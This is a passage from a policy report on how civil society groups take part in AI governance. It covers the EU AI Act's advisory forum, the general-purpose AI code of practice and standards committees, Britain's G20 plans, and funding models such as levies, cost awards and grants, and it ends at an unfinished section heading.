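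The index records whether arrangements exist, not whether they make a difference. TUAC can read a draft and propose a sentence, while a country's advisory council might meet once a year to hear a speech, and both could count as working arrangements. Governments that publish more also leave more evidence for researchers to find. The figure of 36 is mainly useful for showing how rare even basic channels are.

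### Britain's G20 presidency

Britain will chair the G20 in 2027 and wants AI to be one of the main subjects. Andy Burnham told his party's conference in the autumn that he would put AI "centre stage" and then develop a "new global code" (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). The code would aim to secure the benefits of AI while being "clear-eyed about its risks". Narayan said in his October speech that the AI Security Institute would play a significant part in shaping a shared understanding of technical standards.

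The G20 already has groups that could speak for workers and the public on such a code. The Labour 20 (L20) brings together unions from the member countries. The International Trade Union Confederation and TUAC run it, so the people who comment on OECD drafts could pursue the same ideas at the G20. The Civil 20 (C20) does a similar job for charities and campaign groups. Both usually write recommendations and present them to ministers or leaders. Neither has a vote or a right to see the drafts, and the attention they get depends largely on which country holds the chair.

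Nothing in Burnham's promise, Narayan's remarks or the guardrails the prime minister set out on 30 November gives either group a part in writing the code. Both groups may be active in 2027 anyway, and the government could invite them to its meetings on AI. But the groups often deliver their recommendations shortly before the leaders meet, when officials have already agreed most of the text. To affect the code, they would need to see it months earlier, as TUAC does at the OECD.

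The government would find it awkward to refuse, because Britain belongs to the Freedom Online Coalition, and Rösti was speaking for the Coalition when he asked the UN for a process that included everyone. The government could send the L20 and C20 its own first draft, give them six weeks to comment and publish a reply, all without permission from China, Saudi Arabia or any other G20 member.

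## Civil society in the European Union's AI rules and standards

The European Union, unlike Britain, has written a role for civil society into its law on AI. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets requirements for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. It also puts duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models", roughly what British officials call foundation models. The Act left much of the detail for later, and civil society groups can try to influence that detail through an advisory forum, a code of practice for model developers and the committees that write technical standards. The EU pays some groups to work on standards, but it does not pay members of the forum and did not pay the groups that helped with the code.

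### The advisory forum

Article 67 of the Act created a forum to advise the European Commission, which is the EU's executive, and the AI Board, which represents the member states. The forum's main contact is the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models.

The law, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 67*, requires a "balanced selection" of members from industry, start-ups, smaller firms, civil society and academia, and a balance between commercial and non-commercial interests. Universities are non-commercial too, so the law doesn't require equal numbers of companies and campaigners. A forum with 87 members from business, 60 from universities and 27 from charities and unions could probably meet the requirement.

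The European Commission chose the 174 members of the AI Act Advisory Forum from more than 700 applications. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), which has a staff member on the forum, counted 36 members who represent registered non-profits, or 21%, in *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). It concluded that only a fifth of the seats had gone to groups working for rights and the public interest. The true share could be lower because many trade associations are also registered as non-profits, though some academics on the forum may share the public-interest groups' concerns. ECNL's count is still the best available guide to how few members come from organised civil society.

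The forum can prepare opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board asks for them. Article 67 doesn't expressly allow the forum to issue opinions on subjects of its own choosing, and it doesn't require the Commission to reply to the opinions it requests. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has slightly stronger obligations to its consumer panel.

The forum has two ways around this. It must publish an annual report on its activities, in which members could record, for example, that they had offered to advise on hiring software and nobody had accepted. The Commission must also consult it before requesting new technical standards or writing "common specifications", which are rules the Commission can draft itself if suitable standards don't exist. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Advisory Forum* (2026) traces these consultation duties to Articles 40 and 41 of the Act.

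### Nine months of waiting

Applications to join the forum closed on 14 September 2025, but the Commission did not announce the members until 1 June 2026. In April, 30 organisations and five researchers complained about the delay in a letter to the head of the AI Office, published by ECNL (2026). The organisations included the European consumer organisation BEUC, a federation of public service unions, and groups representing disabled people and ethnic minorities, much the same range that the Ada Lovelace Institute had in mind for Britain.

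The signatories said that discussions about how to apply the Act were taking place mainly between the AI Office and the AI Board. A group could still contribute if it knew the right officials and worked near Brussels, but many groups that work with the people most affected by AI don't. The signatories welcomed the AI Office's occasional consultations but wanted them to be more predictable, partly because they needed time to raise money and free up staff.

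EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, announced the letter in *The EU AI Office must prioritise setting up the Advisory Forum* (2026), which called the forum the "only formal mechanism" for civil society to take part in carrying out the Act. This is true of the bodies the Act created, but an older law gives some groups a formal role in writing the standards the Act relies on.

The delay mattered most for the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that postponed some of the Act's main requirements. The forum first met on 19 June 2026, 19 days before the EU adopted the amendments on 8 July. That was too little time for a new body of 174 people to influence a text negotiators had been working on for months. ECNL says the forum also missed work on guidelines for high-risk systems.

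The Omnibus did not change the forum itself. In this part of the Act, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Articles 64 and 69 but none between them, so Article 67 remains as it was in 2024.

The forum met again in Brussels on 16 November, when members adopted rules of procedure and elected two co-chairs, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, which had signed the April letter, represents non-commercial views, and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese software company Starkdata represents commercial ones. The AI Office had begun enforcing much of the Act in August, more than three months before the forum had chairs or rules of procedure.

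A co-chair may be worth more to civil society than several ordinary seats. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports that the forum's leaders attended a meeting of the AI Board two days after the election (Uuk, 2026). The board is made up of representatives of 27 governments, whom a charity could otherwise spend months trying to meet.

At the November meeting, the AI Office suggested subjects on which it might want advice, and members split into groups to discuss either AI companions or AI agents. Consumer and children's groups should have plenty to say about companions. But if a subgroup of 20 has the same make-up as the whole forum, only about four of its members will come from non-profits. They would have more influence if an opinion had to record disagreements, not just the majority's view.

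Participation in the Advisory Forum "is not remunerated", according to *Call for applications to join the Advisory Forum under the AI Act* (2025), a notice that ECTP, a construction research network, circulated to its members. A company can treat the time as part of its lobbying budget, but a small charity has to take it from its other work.

The Commission treats its scientific advisers differently. It appointed a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts together with the forum, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). CADE's *EU seeks experts for new scientific panel to oversee AI Act implementation* explains that the panel's experts can be paid for leading or contributing to particular pieces of work, and the EU reimburses their travel. The Omnibus also simplified the fees that national governments pay for the panel's advice.

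This makes some sense, because a scientist who writes a technical assessment is doing a defined job, while a lobbyist who attends a meeting is pursuing an employer's interests. But the forum's members also have to write opinions, and an advice charity could spend as long preparing an account of how people use AI companions as a scientist spends on a paper. The Commission could pay for that work without paying companies to attend.

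### The code of practice for general-purpose models

Civil society had a much larger but looser role in writing the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The voluntary code sets out how developers can meet the Act's requirements on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety. Following it gives companies a simpler way to show the Commission that they comply.

The AI Office opened the process on 30 September 2024 with an online meeting of almost 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and groups representing authors and publishers. They joined four working groups, led by independent academics and other experts who wrote the drafts. The first dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three with different parts of managing serious risks. Participants could comment in writing on each draft and attend online meetings.

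The deadlines for commenting on drafts of the code were tight. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft in November. The second appeared on 19 December, with comments due by 15 January, which was difficult for a charity whose only policy officer was away over Christmas. Participants had 19 days to comment on the third, in March.

Developers of general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs. In April 2025 two campaign groups that monitor lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, complained in an investigation called *Coded for privileged access* that developers could discuss the text in these smaller sessions, while other participants could often only post questions online and vote for each other's with emojis. Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for press freedom, had already left the process in protest at what it saw as the industry's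 excessive influence.

The Commission publicly explained that the code was addressed mainly to developers, so the chairs needed to hear from them in more detail. The Act gives this some support, because it lets the AI Office invite developers to "participate" in drawing up codes, while civil society, academics and others "may support the process". The Omnibus changed how the Commission assesses codes but kept that distinction.

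This is a fair argument for holding the workshops, since only the developers could explain whether a proposed test would work on their systems, and the code would have been useless if none of them had signed it. But it does little to justify giving nobody else a similar session. Authors were not going to sign the code, for example, yet they knew more than the developers about whether its copyright rules would let authors find out who had used their books.

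Some of the frustration was unavoidable with so many participants. If 1,000 people divide equally into four groups that each meet for two hours, everyone has less than 30 seconds to speak. Voting on questions is a sensible way to run such a meeting. But the AI Office could have asked consumer groups, unions and rights organisations to choose a dozen delegates and given them the same time with the chairs as the developers had.

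It is harder to show that access changed the text. The third draft removed large-scale discrimination from the risks that developers had to assess in every case, and moved risks to fundamental rights to a list that developers could choose to consider. Civil society groups objected, as did several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act. One defence of the change was that these harms depend heavily on how someone uses a model, and that other parts of the Act cover uses in hiring or policing.

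The final code, published on 10 July 2025, partly reversed the change. Developers must consider risks to fundamental rights and to society as a whole when deciding which serious risks their models might pose. They must always assess four specific risks: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The objections may have helped, but the politicians' complaints probably had more influence than the online comments.

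The developers could also refuse to sign, an advantage that no arrangement of the meetings could remove. Meta refused, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other leading developers signed. Drafters who added a demanding safeguard had to consider which companies it might drive away, but they did not have to weaken safeguards to keep charities from walking out.

Companies still have more regular contact now that the code is finished. Those that signed it belong to a Signatory Taskforce, which discusses how to apply it and has met at least four times. The forum, which has a much wider remit, has met twice. The Taskforce's meetings help companies understand their obligations, but also let them argue for more lenient readings of the text. The AI Office could reduce that risk by sending the forum the Taskforce's agendas and asking for comments before settling any disputed point.

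### Why technical standards matter

The Act's requirements for high-risk systems are often general. A supplier of hiring software, for example, must examine its data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act doesn't specify which tests to run. European technical standards are meant to provide these details.

The Commission requests a "harmonised standard", the European standards organisations write it, and the Commission then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, regulators must presume that a system which meets the standard also meets the requirements of the Act that the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a company that uses another method has to show for itself that the method meets those requirements.

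Suppose a standard required suppliers of hiring software to test it with pairs of CVs, identical except that one had a man's name and the other a woman's, and check that the scores matched. The software in the earlier example, which marks people down for gaps in their work history, would pass because both CVs in each pair would have the same gaps. It would still reject more women, because more women take time off to care for children. If the standard required nothing else on this point, the supplier would be presumed to comply with the law, and a charity would have to persuade the regulator that the standard itself was inadequate.

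A union expert who saw the draft early enough could prevent this by proposing, in perhaps two sentences, that suppliers also compare results for real applicants. Without that change, equality law would still apply to the employer, but a rejected applicant would have to bring a case after the harm had occurred.

JTC 21, a joint committee of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC, writes most of the AI standards. It has taken longer than the Commission wanted, and the Omnibus cites the delay as one reason for amending the Act. The requirements for systems such as hiring software were due to apply in August 2026 but will now apply from 2 December 2027, so job applicants will wait another 16 months for that protection.

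### Paid to take part, without a vote

Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standards, has given some civil society groups a formal and funded role since 2013. The standards organisations must encourage small firms and consumer, environmental and social groups to take part, and the Commission can give grants to one European organisation for each of those interests. These organisations are ANEC for consumers, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) for workers, ECOS for environmental groups and Small Business Standards for small firms.

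The grants pay for staff and for experts who attend meetings and comment on drafts. This is the closest EU arrangement to what the Ada Lovelace Institute called a formal, funded channel. An expert can follow a standard for years, and ANEC does not have to ask companies for money.

The table shows what a funded body such as ANEC or the ETUC can do at each stage.

| Stage | What the funded body can do | Who decides |
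|---|---|---|
| Commission prepares a request for a standard | Comment on the proposed request | Commission, with a committee of national officials |
| Experts write the draft | Send experts, propose wording and argue for it | Experts by consensus, under a committee of national delegations |
| National bodies consult on the draft | Submit comments and a formal opinion | National standards bodies vote |
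| Final vote, if there is one | Submit a formal opinion | National standards bodies vote |
| Commission considers giving the standard legal effect | Raise concerns with the Commission | Commission |

Funded bodies have the best opportunity to influence a standard during drafting, when a good argument can win over the other experts without a vote. Their opinions at the later stages do not count towards the result. In 2022 the EU strengthened the national standards bodies by requiring that only they take the key decisions on standards the Commission has requested. The rule was mainly meant to limit the power of large companies, some of them foreign, in a third standards organisation where companies can vote directly. It also confirmed that consumer groups and unions would have no vote.

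Leaving the vote with national bodies is reasonable in principle, because they are supposed to gather views from everyone in their country, including consumers, and a separate vote for ANEC could count some consumers twice. But many national committees on AI have few or no consumer members, so their votes are unlikely to reflect consumers' views.

Pressure to finish quickly can also reduce the influence of those without a vote. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed delayed AI standards to be published after a successful public consultation, without a final vote. They also had a small group of experts complete some of the most delayed drafts. Both companies and the people the Act is meant to protect needed the standards. But ANEC and the ETUC lost a chance to object to late changes, and a small drafting group is harder to monitor than a full committee.

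The system also leaves out many of the groups that signed the letter about the forum. To qualify for funding, an organisation must have a mandate from national groups in at least two-thirds of the member states, or 18 of the 27. This stops a company from setting up a fake consumer group to collect a grant. It also rules out most specialist groups on AI, and no funded body exists mainly to represent disabled people, migrants or victims of discrimination. Unfunded groups have to find their own money or persuade ANEC or the ETUC to take up their case.

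British groups have kept more influence over these standards than over the rest of the EU's rules. The British Standards Institution (BSI) remained a full member of CEN and CENELEC after Brexit, so it still votes on European AI standards. A British consumer expert can join the relevant BSI committee and help decide how Britain votes. The TUC has another route as a member of the ETUC, but neither route could give a British union a seat on the forum.

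### Who sits on the standards committee

In its January 2025 report *Bias baked in*, Corporate Europe Observatory identified 143 members of JTC 21. It found that 55% worked for companies or consultancies, while 9%, or about 13 people, came from civil society. Several of the corporate members worked for large American companies, including Microsoft, IBM, Amazon and Google.

Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying. Its researchers had to identify the members themselves, so they may have missed or misclassified some. A consultant, for example, might work for a technology company one month and a government department the next. The count also predates the faster procedure of October 2025, and the membership may have changed since. Even if the researchers had missed 13 more people from civil society and nobody else, civil society's share would have been only 17%.

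The national bodies hold the votes, so a company doesn't gain any by sending more people. But with more people it can follow several of the committee's working groups at once, while a charity with only one expert has to choose among them. That expert may be the only person in the room who knows how a rejected applicant would complain.

The two counts are hard to compare because the forum's 21% covers registered non-profits, while the committee's 9% covers people whom the researchers classed as civil society. The difference therefore doesn't mean that the unpaid forum is twice as open. Forum members get two full meetings a year and a chance to answer the Commission's questions, whereas one of the 13 people on the standards committee might rewrite the sentence that determines how thousands of companies test their software.

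Companies have good reason to send many experts to the working groups, because standards need people who know how to build and test AI systems, and companies employ them. Removing half of these experts would slow the work without helping consumers. Paying for ten more experts on discrimination, disability and employment would probably do more good, particularly if they could divide the working groups among themselves.

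### The Civil Society Platform

In the summer of 2026 the Commission invited applications to join a new Civil Society Platform, a permanent forum for discussion with up to 30 non-profit organisations. Members will serve for three years, and two places are for groups active in countries that hope to join the EU, according to the call circulated by BCSDN, a network of civil society groups in the Balkans.

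Philea's *European Commission opens call to express interest* (2026), a notice from an association of European foundations, describes the Platform's focus as the EU's basic values, particularly fundamental rights, democracy, equality and the rule of law. AI is not one of the Platform's named subjects, but members could reasonably raise police use of facial recognition, or hiring software that discriminates against women. They would find it harder to make time for the details of a testing standard, although the Commission has left open the possibility of adding other policy areas.

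The Platform may still indirectly help groups that work on AI. It is part of an EU strategy in which the Commission promises predictable, transparent and inclusive dialogue with civil society, and the signatories of the April letter quoted those principles to the AI Office. If officials delay another AI consultation for seven months, a member could ask the Commission at the next meeting why it isn't following its own strategy.

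In March, the European Economic and Social Committee, a much older body, announced that it also plans to take part in the Platform and host its annual summit (EESC, 2026). National governments nominate its members, who come from employers' organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups. The EU pays their travel costs and a daily allowance. The EU's treaties require lawmakers to consult the committee on many laws, including the Digital Omnibus, on which it gave an opinion. Unions therefore had a formal and partly funded way to comment on the amendments while the AI Act's own forum still had no members. But the committee's opinions are not binding, and it deals mainly with proposed laws, so it can't replace regular contact with the AI Office once a law is in force.

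The Platform's members will also need money to prepare for its meetings. The EU is planning a programme called AgoraEU to support culture, media and civil society from 2028 to 2034. Civil Society Europe's *Press releases & news* reports that member states have proposed cutting the programme's budget from €8.6 billion to €6 billion, and that the network helped to organise a protest in Brussels on 29 October. The proposal is still under negotiation, and civil society groups share the programme with broadcasters, journalists and artists, so it is unclear how much they would lose. A cut of that size would still make it harder for smaller groups to use the places that the EU has begun to offer them.

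## How participation is paid for

In 2023, the Ada Lovelace Institute called for funded channels for civil society and offered the government two British precedents. One was a group of charities that the government pays to advise on health policy in England. The other was Open Banking, which included consumers and small businesses in its governance but, according to critics, did not fund their work.

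### The Health and Wellbeing Alliance

The Voluntary, Community and Social Enterprise (VCSE) Health and Wellbeing Alliance began in 2017, when the health department and two other public bodies chose 21 members from more than 180 applicants. The government's *VCSE Health and Wellbeing Alliance members announced* (2017) lists Citizens Advice, Age UK and Homeless Link among the members. About half of the members were consortia, so 51 organisations took part.

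The government recruited a smaller group for 2021 to 2024. *VCSE Health and Wellbeing Alliance 2021-24* (2020), its guide for applicants, asked for non-profit organisations with national reach that worked with people who face discrimination or unusually poor health, or on the wider causes of ill health. Local groups could qualify by forming a consortium. The government did not want charities devoted to a single medical condition, which ruled out some of the richest health charities. A panel of officials assessed the applications, and ministers made the final choice.

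Each member could bid for £80,000 to £97,000 a year, and a coordinating organisation for £75,000 to £90,000. The government also expected to fund up to five joint projects a year, at up to £70,000 each. If 16 members, the coordinator and five projects all received the maximum, the cost would be £1.99 million a year. This is almost the same as the £2 million a year reported in *FFT and Roma Support Group among charities to tackle health inequalities*, an announcement by Friends, Families and Travellers, one of the members.

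In return, members had to join working groups, gather the views of the people they worked with, warn officials about emerging problems and keep other charities informed. They agreed a work plan each year and reported on it every quarter, and their chief executives met senior officials annually. Officials could also ask a member to pause planned work to deal with something urgent. A charity could therefore employ someone to do this work instead of adding it to someone's existing full-time job.

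*Evaluation of the new Voluntary, Community and Social Enterprise Health and Wellbeing Programme* (Ecorys, 2021) studied the first Alliance for the health department. Under an earlier scheme, charities had received equal grants and largely set their own work programmes. The Alliance gave officials more control, on the theory that they would take more notice of work they had asked for. This approach is sensible, but it favours questions that officials already have. A charity that discovered an unexpected problem with an AI system would need some time that was not already committed to other work.

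The officials Ecorys interviewed generally liked the Alliance, but staff at other voluntary organisations tended not to know about it. Some interviewees also valued it as a way to get public money to charities close to failing. That may be a worthwhile aim, but a fund for participation could easily turn into general support for struggling organisations. The evaluation was small, drawing on 10 interviews with policy officials, visits to three members, brief information from 16 of the 21 members, and 54 survey responses, mostly from organisations likely to have had some contact with the Alliance. It is better evidence of how the scheme worked than of whether it improved people's health.

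The Alliance's own figures are more impressive. The *Impact Report* by National Voices, one of the two charities that coordinate the Alliance, counts 192 projects between 2021 and 2024 and says almost 10,000 people from marginalised communities had a chance to shape policy. Even if the projects had used the whole £2 million a year, they would have cost an average of only about £31,000 each. But these figures measure activity, so a leaflet and a change in national policy would each count as one project.

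Some of the work resembles what a similar body might do on AI. National Voices' *VCSE Health and Wellbeing Alliance Resource Library* includes a 2025 study of people who distrust online health services. The Good Things Foundation, the digital inclusion charity that did the study, worked with people who had been shut out of digital services to produce a leaflet for others in the same position. The charity could use much the same method to find out why patients abandon an AI system that decides how urgently they need a doctor.

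The Alliance seems to have continued working into 2026, but the sources cited here do not show whether it still had funding that December. The government planned for it to run until March 2024, subject to annual budget approval, and later kept it going. National Voices' *Annual Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 March 2025* (2025) records that the charity helped to secure a one-year extension. In May 2025 DHSC (2025), the health department, asked voluntary organisations about future policy on working with them, gave them just over three weeks to reply and did not plan to publish the findings. The online library lists a British Red Cross report from 2026, and NAVCA's *Health and Wellbeing Alliance*, an undated page by the other coordinator, describes the Alliance as running.

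### Open Banking's two representatives

Open Banking began when the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ordered nine of the largest banks to let customers share their account data securely with other companies. The banks had to pay for a new body to write the technical standards. Its steering group included a consumer representative, Faith Reynolds, and a small business representative, Mark Chidley, alongside people from banks and technology firms. A trustee made the final decisions.

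The two representatives gave consumers and small firms a detailed agenda of their own. In a 2019 report, they and their co-authors estimated that Open Banking could be worth up to £12 billion a year to consumers and £6 billion to small businesses. They also considered which services would be most useful to people short of money. Later, in *The Consumer and Small Business Blueprint for Open Banking*, Reynolds and Chidley set out what they wanted from the scheme in future. It is hard to tell which of the scheme's rules would have been different without them, because the trustee and the CMA were also supposed to protect customers.

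The Blueprint had some support from a senior manager at the Open Banking body. It also drew on Citizens Advice, Macmillan Cancer Support, the European consumer organisation BEUC and several independent experts. One contributor came from the Finance Innovation Lab, a charity that works for a fairer financial system. The Lab made the criticism about funding that the Ada Lovelace Institute cited.

The criticism matters most for the organisations behind the two representatives. A bank could send a fraud specialist to one meeting and a lawyer to the next. If Reynolds wanted to know how data sharing might affect someone who had stopped work during cancer treatment, she needed an adviser at a charity to spend time on the question. Unless the charity received a fee, its donors paid for that time. The banks were already funding the new body, so a budget for consumer groups would have added little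 to their costs.

The consumer seat was not secure either. When the CMA consulted on a successor body, FDATA, a trade association for companies that use financial data, thought the proposed board of at least eight people might be unwieldy. It suggested dropping the separate consumer representative and giving two independent directors a duty to consult forums of consumers, small firms and retailers. A smaller board might well have made decisions faster. But if nobody paid the members of the consumer forum, the change would have replaced a consumer representative on the board with several unpaid ones who were only consulted.

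### Levies on an industry

A levy makes an industry pay for its customers' representation. In the energy market, Citizens Advice publishes a draft work plan each year for comment, and ministers approve the plan and its budget. The regulator, Ofgem, collects the money, along with its own running costs, by charging licensed companies, which pass the charges on in bills. If the work cost, say, £5 million a year, each of Britain's roughly 28 million households would pay about 18p a year.

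This arrangement has lasted, and the levy continued after the advocate changed in 2014. Stable funding lets Citizens Advice keep specialists in price caps and supplier finances, who may still work there when a problem they warned about occurs.

Australia uses a levy to pay for an independent organisation that represents telecoms customers. The Australian Communications Consumer Action Network (ACCAN) opened in 2009, and its members include other consumer and community organisations. Under the Telecommunications Act 1997, the government makes a grant for consumer representation, then recovers the cost through charges on telecoms companies. For much of its history, ACCAN has received a little over A$2 million a year. It has spent some of this on small research grants to other groups.

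The grant goes through the government, so ACCAN does not have to ask the companies it criticises for money. The government reviewed the arrangement in 2016 and kept it. ACCAN and other consumer groups campaigned for years for stronger protection for customers who could not pay their bills, and in 2024 the regulator introduced enforceable rules on financial hardship. The minister had directed the regulator to act, so the rules were not solely ACCAN's achievement. But ACCAN was able to keep working on an unglamorous problem for years, which a charity funded by short grants might have struggled to do.

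Britain could not copy either levy directly for AI, because companies do not need a licence to develop or use it, so Parliament would have to decide who pays. A charge on the few largest developers would be cheap to collect but would miss most of the firms that sell hiring software. A charge on every business that uses AI would soon cover most of the economy. The nearest existing arrangement is probably Ofcom's fees for large online services, to which Parliament could add a small sum for consumer representation. That would help with chatbots and social networks, but not with an employer's private software.

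### Cost awards in California

Since the 1980s, California has paid groups that improve its utility regulator's decisions. The California Public Utilities Commission sets prices and rules for privately owned electricity, gas, water and telephone companies, in proceedings that look rather like court cases. A group that wants payment goes through these steps:

1. Soon after the case begins, normally within 30 days of the first procedural conference, the group gives notice that it intends to claim. It describes the work it plans and estimates the cost.
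2. It shows that it represents customers and that taking part would cause "significant financial hardship". An association can do this by showing that each member has only a small amount at stake compared with the cost of the case.
3. It takes part at its own expense, for instance by submitting evidence and questioning the company's witnesses.
4. Within 60 days of the final decision, it submits a claim with records of its hours.
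5. The commission decides whether the group made a "substantial contribution" and whether its hours and rates were reasonable. The law gives it 75 days.
6. The utility pays, normally within 30 days, and recovers the money from its customers.

A group makes a substantial contribution if its work substantially assisted the commission, which adopted at least part of its factual claims, legal arguments or recommendations. Suppose a group opposes the whole of a $100 million price rise, and the commission cuts the rise to $80 million because of the group's evidence on maintenance costs. The group can claim for that evidence, and may receive its full costs even though it lost most of the argument. The commission can refuse to pay for work that merely duplicated someone else's.

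Rates follow what people with similar training and experience earn, including those who work for the utilities. Experienced lawyers can receive more than $500 an hour, so consumer groups can compete to hire good lawyers. Total awards have ranged from a few million dollars in some years to more than $10 million in others. $10 million is about 26 cents for each of California's 39 million people. The state auditor concluded in 2013 that the commission generally made awards according to the law, but found weaknesses in how it ran the scheme, including late decisions.

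Payment can take a long time even when everyone meets the deadlines. Suppose a group starts work in January 2027 and the commission decides the case in June 2028. If the group claims in August and the commission takes its full 75 days, the money arrives around December, almost two years after the work began. The group might claim $75,000 for 250 hours at $300 an hour, and lose $15,000 of it because the commission thought 50 hours unnecessary.

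An established organisation with several cases can absorb such a loss, because an award from one case pays for work on the next. This helps explain why The Utility Reform Network, a consumer group founded in 1973, has long been one of the main recipients. A new group would find that much harder. In March 2025, National Voices had enough reserves to cover about four months of its core costs, which its trustees considered adequate. A charity in that position could not safely pay a lawyer for two years in the hope of getting the money back.

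The test also requires a formal decision, so that a group's contribution can be measured against it. The commission gives reasons for its decisions, so a group can point to the paragraph that adopted its argument. Britain's AI Security Institute issues no equivalent when it chooses which risks to study. Cost awards would suit super-complaints better, because Ofcom has to publish a reasoned response. A charity that tests a chatbot currently has to fund the work itself. With cost awards, Ofcom could pay for the tests from its industry fees if they led it to open an investigation.

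### Grants in advance at the Federal Trade Commission

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers and competition, tried to avoid the delay by agreeing to fund groups before they did the work. Congress gave it this power in January 1975, in a law that also made its rule-making more formal. Groups would have to present evidence and question witnesses at hearings, which many could not afford.

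An applicant had to show that it represented an interest that would otherwise be inadequately represented, that the FTC needed to hear from that interest to reach a fair decision, and that it couldn't afford to take part. The FTC then approved a budget for lawyers, expert witnesses and other costs. A group did not have to win its argument or prove afterwards that it had changed the rule. Congress limited the scheme to $1 million a year, of which no more than a quarter could go to businesses that a proposed rule would regulate or to their representatives.

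Groups used the money to take part in hearings on subjects such as used cars, funerals and television advertising to children. Barry Boyer, a law professor who studied the scheme for a federal advisory body, reported in 1981 that it brought in people and evidence the hearings would otherwise have lacked. He also found that the quality of the groups' work varied and that their influence on the final rules was often hard to see.

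The scheme's weakness was that the FTC both proposed the rules and chose whom to pay. Businesses accused it of funding its allies. A consumer group that wanted strict rules on used cars might agree with the officials who had drafted them and still know things about buyers that the officials did not, but the FTC could not easily prove that it had chosen the group for that knowledge.

The dispute became part of a wider backlash against the agency. In 1978 the FTC proposed restricting television advertising to children, which angered broadcasters, food companies and many members of Congress. In 1980 Congress cut back the agency's powers, limited how much each group could receive for participating and reserved part of the money for small businesses. The funding stopped soon afterwards, and Congress repealed the power to provide it in 1994. An independent body might have chosen the same groups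 and raised less suspicion of favouritism, but it could hardly have protected them from a Congress that disliked the rules they supported.

### Paid time for union representatives

Employers already pay for one kind of participation by British unions. Under a 1992 Act, an employer that recognises a union must give the union's representatives reasonable time off, on normal pay, for negotiations, related duties and relevant training. Separate regulations from 1977 give similar rights to union safety representatives. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends similar rights to union equality representatives, who might be concerned with software that recommends people for promotion.

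Some evidence suggests that the wider arrangement works. A 1995 study of British workplaces by the economists Barry Reilly, Pierella Paci and Peter Holl found 5.7 fewer injuries per 1,000 workers where unions chose all the employee members of joint safety committees than where managers dealt with safety alone. The study compared existing workplaces, so the union presence may not explain the whole difference. It also covered physical injuries, which are easier to see and count than an unfair ranking by software.

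These rights cover only a representative's dealings with their own employer. A union representative at a warehouse could get paid time to negotiate over its scheduling system, but not to advise the AI Security Institute for a day. The rights do not apply to unions that the employer does not recognise.

Time is also of limited use to a representative who doesn't understand the system. In its 2023 *Consultation response to AI White Paper*, the TUC, a union federation, asked for public funding to help unions train workers and representatives to use AI and negotiate over it. It also wanted help for unions to develop their own AI tools and work with data scientists. At an assumed £150 a day for each place, two days' training for 1,000 representatives would cost £300,000. The law on paid time would require many of their employers to pay their wages during the training.

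The request had a precedent in the Union Learning Fund, which supported training through unions in England from 1998. In its last years it received about £12 million a year. An evaluation for the TUC's learning organisation estimated that each £1 brought more than £12 in benefits to workers and employers, mostly from higher earnings and productivity. The TUC had an interest in that result, and such estimates depend heavily on how much of the gain would have happened anyway. The government closed the fund in March 2021, preferring to spend the money on training open to everyone. The rights to paid time survived because they were set in law.

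### Risk, access and permanence

The arrangements differ most in what happens when something goes wrong, such as a lost case or a new minister who dislikes the participants.

| Arrangement | Who bears the financial risk | Who can realistically take part | How a government could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health Alliance grants | Government during the grant; the charity when it ends | A few national organisations and consortia | Decline to approve the next budget |
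| Industry levy | Companies and their customers | Usually one chosen body | Reject its budget, choose another body or change the law |
| California's cost awards | The group, until it receives an award | Groups with savings and legal skills | Change the law |
| FTC advance grants | The agency | Groups the agency chose, including new ones | Withhold the money |
| Paid time for representatives | The employer | Representatives of recognised unions | Change the law |

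The schemes that are easiest for a small charity to join tend to be the easiest for a government to cut. Advance grants give a charity money when it needs it, but they usually come from a budget that ministers or legislators review every year. Cost awards give a group the right to claim money without asking a minister first, but only after it has paid for the work. A levy can combine early payment with some permanence, but one organisation usually gets nearly all the money, as Citizens Advice does in energy. The EU's grants for consumer and union experts on technical standards similarly fund one body for each interest.

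Legislation makes funding harder to cut but doesn't guarantee it. In June 2025 the British government announced that it would close Healthwatch, a statutory body that collects patients' views, and its 153 local organisations. Tanner (2026), in *Plans to abolish Healthwatch spark fears for patient voice in NHS*, reports that the government made this decision because an official review had concluded that too many organisations were gathering feedback. The closure was still only a plan nine months later, which gave Healthwatch's supporters time to object, whereas a charity whose annual grant ends in March may have only a few weeks.

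The need for reliable funding has probably grown. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Civic space consultation* surveyed almost 700 human rights and other civil society organisations in spring 2026 about their experiences in 2025, and 42% reported funding cuts. Some linked the cuts to political changes, including reductions in American funding. Organisations that rarely or never joined government consultations most often said this was because they had limited capacity or didn't know about the opportunities.

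The survey covered EU countries, Albania, North Macedonia and Serbia, and organisations chose whether to answer, so it can't be used to estimate figures for Britain or for groups that work on AI. It supports the institute's claim that a lack of resources keeps organisations away, but it also suggests that money alone won't bring them in, because charities can't apply to join processes they don't know about. Despite the cuts, 70% of respondents in the EU took part in government decision-making regularly or occasionally. Many of them had little confidence that their views would be considered, which a grant would not change.

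### Whether Britain has created a fund

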